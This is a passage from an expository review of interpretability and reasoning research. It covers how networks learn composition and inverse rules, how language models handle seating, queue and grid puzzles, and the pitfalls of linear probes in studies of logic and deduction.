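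The trained linear networks fit this account. In the inverse world, the average cosine between M_a x_s and x_a(s) was 0.89 after compositional training and 0.00 after next-state training. The figures were 0.87 and 0.00 between M_R M_L and the identity. The argument is exact only in the ideal linear case, but matrices fitted to the nonlinear networks gave similar results.

These results don't show that next-token prediction always prevents a network from learning rules. Othello-GPT and the taxi networks are given the moves but not the board or intersection after each move, so their training already hides the intermediate states. The orbit network is given every position, which makes its task closer to next-state training. Detkov and Thomson also retrained a published model of three bodies under gravity to predict two steps ahead from one frame, and its score for predictions ten steps ahead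 rose from 74 to 90 per cent. They did not test whether the model had learned the law of gravity.

### Rules that return to the start

The periodic rule failed even when the training paths were long enough to contain the whole cycle and training lasted ten times as long. Suppose action A leads from s₀ to s₁, then s₂, then s₃, and the last step back to s₀ is missing from the training data. If A is the only action, no other transition starts at s₃ or ends at s₀, so the network is never trained on s₃ as an input or s₀ as an answer.

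In the main experiment's periodic worlds, the second action connected states at random, so a linear network would need at least 1,023 dimensions to apply both actions consistently to 1,024 distinct states. These networks had far fewer. The transformer got 99.3 per cent of the withheld transitions right when the second action was replaced with one that does nothing, and 96.2 per cent when it was replaced with one that commutes with A. So the networks can learn the periodic rule, but only if the other actions allow a compact representation of the states.

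### How far a rule reaches

Suppose actions F and R commute, and the training data show that F leads from 1 to 0, R leads from 0 to 2, and R leads from 1 to 3. Going from 1 by F and then R ends at 2, so going by R and then F must also end at 2. Since R leads from 1 to 3, F must lead from 3 to 2. This missing transition has a *proof depth* of 1 because it takes one round of inference from the training data. Some missing transitions follow only from other missing ones. A transition that needs this one as a premise has a proof depth of 2.

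Detkov and Thomson withheld transitions with depths from 1 to 8. With paths of two actions, compositional training gave these accuracies:

| Proof depth | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 4 | 5% |
| 5 to 8 | chance |

Accumulated errors alone should not cause such a steep fall in accuracy. Each inference uses three other transitions. Even if all three had a depth of 1, and the model got each of them and the last step right 95 per cent of the time, accuracy at depth 2 would be about 81 per cent. Training on paths of three actions raised the measured accuracy at depth 2 by 43 points, so the limit depends heavily on the training paths.

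The networks also learned the transitions in order of depth, and each of the first four depths took about twice as long as the one before. Only 3 per cent of correct answers appeared before the network got the necessary premises right, compared with 11 per cent when the researchers shuffled the transitions within each depth. This suggests that the networks build later conclusions on earlier ones, though the timing does not show how they do it.

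Missing rules also affect planning. In a model of a scanned home, Detkov and Thomson searched for routes to goals where the shortest route used a transition withheld from training. With next-state training, the search failed to reach 40 per cent of the goals because it planned through transitions that don't exist. A planner that used only the transitions in the training data failed on 4 per cent, since it could usually take a detour.

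### Family relations in language models

Detkov and Thomson also fine-tuned four language models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on facts about renamed people. One set of texts named the person in the middle ("Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera"), and the other left that person out ("Dana's parent's parent is Vera"). Both sets also included single facts. They then tested the models on facts the texts did not state directly.

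When the middle person was named, average accuracy on inverse and composition rules was 1 per cent. When that person was left out, the models inferred predecessors from successors 45 per cent of the time and grandparents from parents 73 per cent of the time. In a larger experiment with Wikipedia-style articles, models with 4 to 14 billion parameters named the right grandparent 81 per cent of the time on average, compared with almost never after next-state training.

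The grandparent results are weaker than they look because the model can answer just by learning that two phrases mean the same thing. For example, an article might say that Andrew Ling was the father of Charity Hopkins's mother, and the test then asks for Hopkins's maternal grandfather. Removing such shortcuts in the abstract composition world lowered accuracy from 92 to 50 per cent, and the researchers don't report the same control for the language models. The successor result has no such shortcut, so it is better evidence that the models apply a rule to new facts.

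Neither phrasing taught the models to infer a child from a parent. Reversing this relation is harder because a parent can have several children, so going from a child to a parent and back may lead to a sibling. The researchers isolated this effect in artificial family trees. When every parent had one child, compositional training gave 99 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 63 per cent when each parent had a one-in-ten chance of a second child, and to 3 per cent or less when at least three-quarters of parents had two children.

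## Logic puzzles and newly described worlds in general-purpose models

Most of the networks discussed so far learned a single task from many examples. A general-purpose language model is often given a new task in its prompt, and must infer the task's state from a few sentences using weights it learned from other text.

In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas looked for such a state in the language models BART and T5. They read the state of objects described in a text from the models' activations, and edited that state to change what the models wrote next. Whether the models tracked the objects is disputed. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, counts the study as evidence that such models can't follow a changing situation, and warns that models could have passed earlier tests by using shortcuts.

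In Yang's own 2023 test, which used no probes, ChatGPT had to keep track of ten boxes and ten keys. After a series of steps such as opening a box and taking its key, it had to list which boxes were open and which keys had been taken, 20 facts in all. In one version, random strings replaced the words, so that "NvSWxzvJb(jqC-2)=True" meant that a particular box was open. In others, the prompt reversed the usual meaning of true and false. A model can't answer such questions by copying familiar phrases.

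A typical step changes two facts, so a model that repeated its previous list would get 18 of the 20 right. Yang therefore also scored whether the whole list was correct. ChatGPT could not keep the list correct over time, although the full history was in its prompt. It lost earlier states and made changes that no step had caused, which sometimes produced a correct answer by accident.

### Seating plans and queues

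In 2024, the team behind the taxi-route tests also applied them to language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. Each statement rules out some of the six possible arrangements, and the state is the set that remains. For example, "A is in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" each leave only B-A-C and C-A-B, so the same statements can follow either one. A model fails the compression test if it accepts "B is in seat 1" after one but rejects it after the other.

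GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had only one arrangement left, but it scored 0.21 on compression. The other seven models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. Each compression test tried five continuations, and a model failed if its verdicts disagreed on any of them. If the disagreements were independent, a score of 0.21 would mean that GPT-4 gave matching verdicts on about 73 per cent of continuations (0.73⁵ ≈ 0.21), which is better than guessing but far from reliable. Comparing this score with its perfect accuracy is also a little unfair, because the compression test included puzzles with several arrangements still open, which are harder to track. All eight models have long since been superseded.

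In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) ran a similar test on newer models. They described a queue of 4 to 1,024 people in randomly ordered sentences, one for each pair of neighbours, and asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. A second version described the same queue but turned sentences around, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy".

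With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5 per cent of the original questions correctly. It got both versions right for 56.8 per cent of the queues and exactly one right for 32.7 per cent. If the two answers were unrelated but had the same average accuracy, both would be right about 53 per cent of the time, so success on one version only weakly predicts success on the other.

Some of this disagreement might be randomness in how the model picks its words, but the wording of the sentences also matters. Reshuffling the sentences without rewording them changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points, while rewording all of them lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9.1 points and its agreement by a further 12.4 points.

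The choice of relation matters even more. When the people stood to the left and right of each other, GPT-4.1's average accuracy fell from 93.1 to 70.9 per cent. It answered "yes" to 78 per cent of the questions, although "yes" was correct for only half. That excess of 28 points nearly equals its error rate of 29 per cent, so almost every mistake was a wrong "yes". The Qwen models could handle invented words for comparisons, but with invented words for directions their agreement was no better than chance, even when the prompt explained that the two words were opposites.

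Written reasoning removes most of these failures. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4, in per cent, at four levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Original, up to 1,024 people | Reworded, up to 1,024 | Same answer, up to 1,024 | Original, 2,048 people | Reworded, 2,048 | Same answer, 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 79.2 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 60.5 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 64.5 | 53.0 | 82.5 |
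| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 85.0 | 61.5 | 68.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 67.0 |

At high effort, the third claim, that the model treats equal states alike, holds almost perfectly up to 1,024 people. It fails at 2,048, but the prompts in that test also presented the sentences differently, so length may not be the only cause. High agreement does not guarantee correct answers. At low effort with 2,048 people, the model gave the same answer to both versions 82.5 per cent of the time, but it was wrong on both for roughly a third of the queues. In another experiment, on Qwen3-8B, switching off selected attention heads raised agreement from 81 to 93 per cent but made the answers less accurate.

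A model could get a perfect score without working out the order of the queue, because each person at an end appears in only one sentence, and that sentence settles the answer. The task doesn't require a long chain of inference, so difficulty with such chains doesn't explain the failures.

Training can help a model succeed in more cases without teaching it a general rule. Ordinary fine-tuning taught Qwen3.5-9B other relations perfectly but barely changed its results on "in front of" and "behind". Reinforcement learning on other relations raised its accuracy on that pair from 55.6 to 81.2 per cent, but for queues of 256 or more, the two versions still agreed no more often than chance.

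The same idea applies to probabilities. Suppose a machine is in state A with probability 0.3 and otherwise in state B, and that it fails with probability 0.5 in A and 0.1 in B. Its overall failure rate must be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22, so a model that gives those three probabilities but an overall rate of 0.4 contradicts itself. *Latent Coherence* (2026) checked seven leading models for such contradictions, and two were consistent to within about 2 percentage points on average. Within every model, large contradictions tended to accompany inaccurate answers. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater consistency.

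### A map that the prompt never draws

In the seating and queue puzzles, the facts are given directly in the prompt, but in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues made models infer the layout of a small world. They placed 16 or 25 common, unrelated words on a grid or a line. For a grid, the prompt contained a random walk in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. For a line, it listed pairs of neighbouring words in random order.

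The team first checked whether the layout appeared in the activations of four open models, Gemma 3 at three sizes and OLMo 2. They averaged each word's activation vectors over its recent occurrences and calculated

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖² / Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖²

where h_i is the average vector for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. E is low when neighbouring words have similar vectors. It generally fell as the walk got longer, and distances between the vectors came to match distances in the layout.

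One task was to continue the sequence with any word that could legally follow. The models usually chose a valid word when the sequence was at the start of their own reply, so that they only had to add the next word. They did poorly when the same sequence was in the user's message, even though little more than formatting came between the sequence and the answer. The layout was equally clear in the activations in both cases.

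In the other task, the prompt then gave examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two places below it, and asked about a new word. The examples also show which way is down, which can't be worked out from a walk alone because a walk looks the same if the grid is turned around. On the four-by-four grid, the open models were about 40 per cent accurate on both this rule and a rule that moves one place down.

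Neither score is much higher than a model could get without a map. For the one-step rule, picking a random neighbour from the walk would score 33.3 per cent. For the two-step rule, a model could guess by elimination. The rule's eight possible examples use each of the 16 words once, and the prompt gives six of them. That leaves four words, including the one in the question, so guessing among the other three would also be right a third of the time.

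The models could often work out the rule when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, and some then scored above 75 per cent on the four-by-four grid. Without the coordinates, neither longer walks nor completed examples of the whole task helped. The layout was also less clear in the activations for the example words than in those for the walk. The researchers conclude that the models' representations of the layout are largely "inert", meaning that the models can't use them for the task.

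The conclusion fits the behaviour, but it assumes the models had a usable map. Attention mixes each word with recent words, which in a walk are its neighbours or near neighbours. This alone could make the average vectors of neighbouring words similar, much as traces of earlier text helped produce the ring in Jerpelea's experiment. If so, the models failed because they had no map to use. Editing a word's apparent position and checking whether the answer changes would help distinguish these explanations.

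The strongest models tested were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reason in writing before they answer. Some applied rules reasonably well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Most of them could still continue a walk on a grid well, which only requires finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying a word next to it. Applying the rule requires knowing the overall layout.

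Both Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when the prompt gave the coordinates. When asked what structure lay behind a walk, they usually recognised a grid of the right size, though the grading did not depend on whether they could place the words on it. Telling the models the size of the grid improved their answers, but they still made mistakes. So they had the most trouble building the map. Limiting written reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse but sometimes made Flash much better. All four models have since been superseded, and these results may not hold for their successors.

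### Readable answers and wrong outputs

Jiang and Zhai also probed Qwen3.5-9B on their queues. For short queues, a linear probe could decode the correct answer from the activations even though the model's answers were strongly biased. The model may have represented the correct answer internally but failed to carry it through to the output.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple example in which that conclusion is wrong. The correct answer is 0 or 1, the activations contain it exactly, and the model outputs whichever answer has the higher score:

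| Correct answer | Score for "0" | Score for "1" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model always outputs 0, so a probe of its activations is right whenever the model is wrong. But the scores also contain the answer, since the score for "1" is higher when 1 is correct. Adding 1.5 to that score would correct every error. Researchers have to compare a decoder of the activations with a decoder of the scores to find out whether information is lost before the output. GPT-4.1's many wrong "yes" answers could come from a similar bias.

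In other cases, a fact that probes can read may have no influence on the output. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) studied the Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. After only 1,000 training steps, linear probes could read the target facts almost perfectly at every size. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no measurable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage.

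The models may still have used the facts, because the direction that is easiest to read may not be the best one to edit, as with the taxi network trained on shortest paths. Near-perfect readings so early in training also suggest that the facts may have been easy to recover from the prompt's wording.

### Kinds of reasoning or kinds of question?

A probe can also be accurate because its labels match something other than the fact it is meant to detect. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one each for deduction (drawing conclusions that must follow), induction (generalising from examples) and abduction (looking for the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy.

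The problem is that all the deductive questions came from one benchmark, all the inductive ones from another and all the abductive ones from a third. A probe for the benchmark therefore had the same labels and necessarily also scored 100 per cent. The abductive questions also had two answer options, while the others had four. The number of options alone should be enough to get two-thirds of the labels right, although the paper reports just 33.3 per cent for this control. There were other clues too, since the probe could still separate the two benchmarks with four options almost perfectly.

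For the main control, Sahoo and colleagues predicted each activation vector from the question's benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, which is chance level, and they concluded that the original probe had detected only the format.

This control removes too much. Predicting the activations from the benchmark amounts to predicting each benchmark's average vector, so subtracting the prediction leaves all three groups with nearly the same average. When the groups' averages are the same, the best weights for a linear probe of this type are zero, and the probe can only guess. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented the kind of reasoning perfectly, because in these data that label is identical to the benchmark. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge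 that the control may remove real information and suggest subtracting only the effects of option count and length.

The study's other evidence is weak. The model's written reasoning was closest to the description of the intended kind of reasoning, out of three, 42.5 per cent of the time, against 33.3 per cent by chance. Pushing the activations from one kind towards another was tested on at most 15 questions that the model had got wrong. This corrected 40 per cent of the answers, compared with an average of 31.7 per cent for random directions, and 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well. The study shows that the perfect score was no evidence for separate kinds of reasoning in the model, but leaves open whether the model has them.

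A probe may also combine the intended fact with a related one. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, argues that accuracy can't detect this. Let T be the fact of interest and N an irrelevant one, each 0 or 1. The scores T and T + 0.5N both rank every case with T = 1 above every case with T = 0, so both have a perfect AUROC, but only the first ignores N. Klein trained probes to read the quality of the service from restaurant reviews in which good food usually went with good service. In one model, changing only the comments about food shifted the scores of equally accurate probes by 54 to 83 per cent of the gap between good and bad service. Training the probes on data without the correlation removed most of this effect.

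The plausibility of a conclusion is an obvious confounder in tests of logic. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found that Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models judged the validity of arguments correctly 81 to 91 per cent of the time without written reasoning, but that plausibility still influenced their judgments. With written reasoning, every model tested was correct more than 89 per cent of the time.

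Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, avoided many of these problems by giving the same instruction for every question and varying only the argument. Some of the arguments used made-up words, which have no plausible or implausible conclusions. For the rule "If the desk is cool, then it is pink", the four basic arguments are:

| Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
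| The desk is cool | It is pink | Yes |
| The desk is not cool | It is not pink | No |
| The desk is pink | It is cool | No |
| The desk is not pink | It is not cool | Yes |

Validity depends on which half of the rule the second premise is about and whether the premise affirms or denies that half. No weighted sum of these two facts separates the valid arguments from the invalid ones. Disc colours in Othello posed the same problem for linear probes. A linear probe for validity should therefore succeed only if the network has already combined the two facts. Probe accuracy was nearly perfect by layer 21 in Qwen3-8B and layer 24 in Gemma 4 12B.

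To test whether the models use this information, Kean and Boix-Adsera searched for the smallest set of directions that was enough for the task. They replaced the activations h at one layer with

μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

where μ is the average activation vector on neutral text and the columns of U are the chosen directions. This keeps the variation along those directions and removes the rest. They chose U to keep the model's answers as close as possible to its normal ones.

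Removing just two directions at layer 22 in Qwen, or one at layer 21 in Gemma, reduced accuracy on the arguments to about chance while largely sparing general knowledge, working memory and multiplication. Several of the spared tasks used the same answer labels, "1" and "2", so the edit did not simply stop the models from writing these answers. The directions also worked for made-up words and for types of sentence not used in the search.

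This supports the second claim, that the models use what the probe reads. Kean and Boix-Adsera describe the directions as core machinery for logic, which seems too strong. One or two numbers can encode the verdict "valid" or "invalid", but earlier layers probably compare the premises to produce that verdict.

### Deduction with every step labelled

To study that kind of computation, researchers need the correct answer for each intermediate step. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) gets these answers by using artificial problems made of facts and if-then rules. Suppose A and B are facts, A and B together imply C, and C implies D. A solver derives C in the first round and D in the second, so D has a depth of 2. The state after each round is the set of statements proved so far, and the solver can label every statement in the problem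 as provable or not.

Vompa and Tammet trained small transformers from scratch to determine whether a chosen statement was provable, either directly or after writing out the steps. Randomly generated problems contain clues that make deduction partly unnecessary. For example, the more often the chosen statement appeared in a problem, the more likely it was to be provable, with a correlation of 0.43. They added altered versions of the problems with similar counts but the opposite answer. The correlation was −0.30 in these versions and 0.08 in the combined data. Because this changes the training data, the shortcut is less useful to the network as well as to a probe.

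Training the networks on written steps also improved the answers they gave directly, without writing steps first. The average gain was 18.9 percentage points on problems of a type not seen in training but of familiar size and depth. Increasing the number of layers from 8 to 128 closed the remaining gap between direct answers and written reasoning on problems up to depth 6, the maximum in training. On deeper problems, writing out the steps still worked better.

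Vompa and Tammet then looked for the intermediate conclusions inside the networks that answered directly. Their probe was untrained, so it could not have learned to do the deductions itself. They compared its readings for all the statements with the solver's labels. The more layers a network had, the more clearly its activations showed which intermediate statements were provable, as one would expect if the network carried out rounds of deduction across its layers.

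Unlike ordinary language models, the networks had help from extra input that marked each symbol as a fact, a premise or a conclusion, and from being able to attend from any part of the problem to any other, including later parts. The readings don't show that the final answer depends on the intermediate conclusions, and Vompa and Tammet present their account of the method as an interpretation. One could test for that dependence by editing the network's internal state to represent C as unprovable, without changing the written problem. If the answer depends on C, the network should then reject D.
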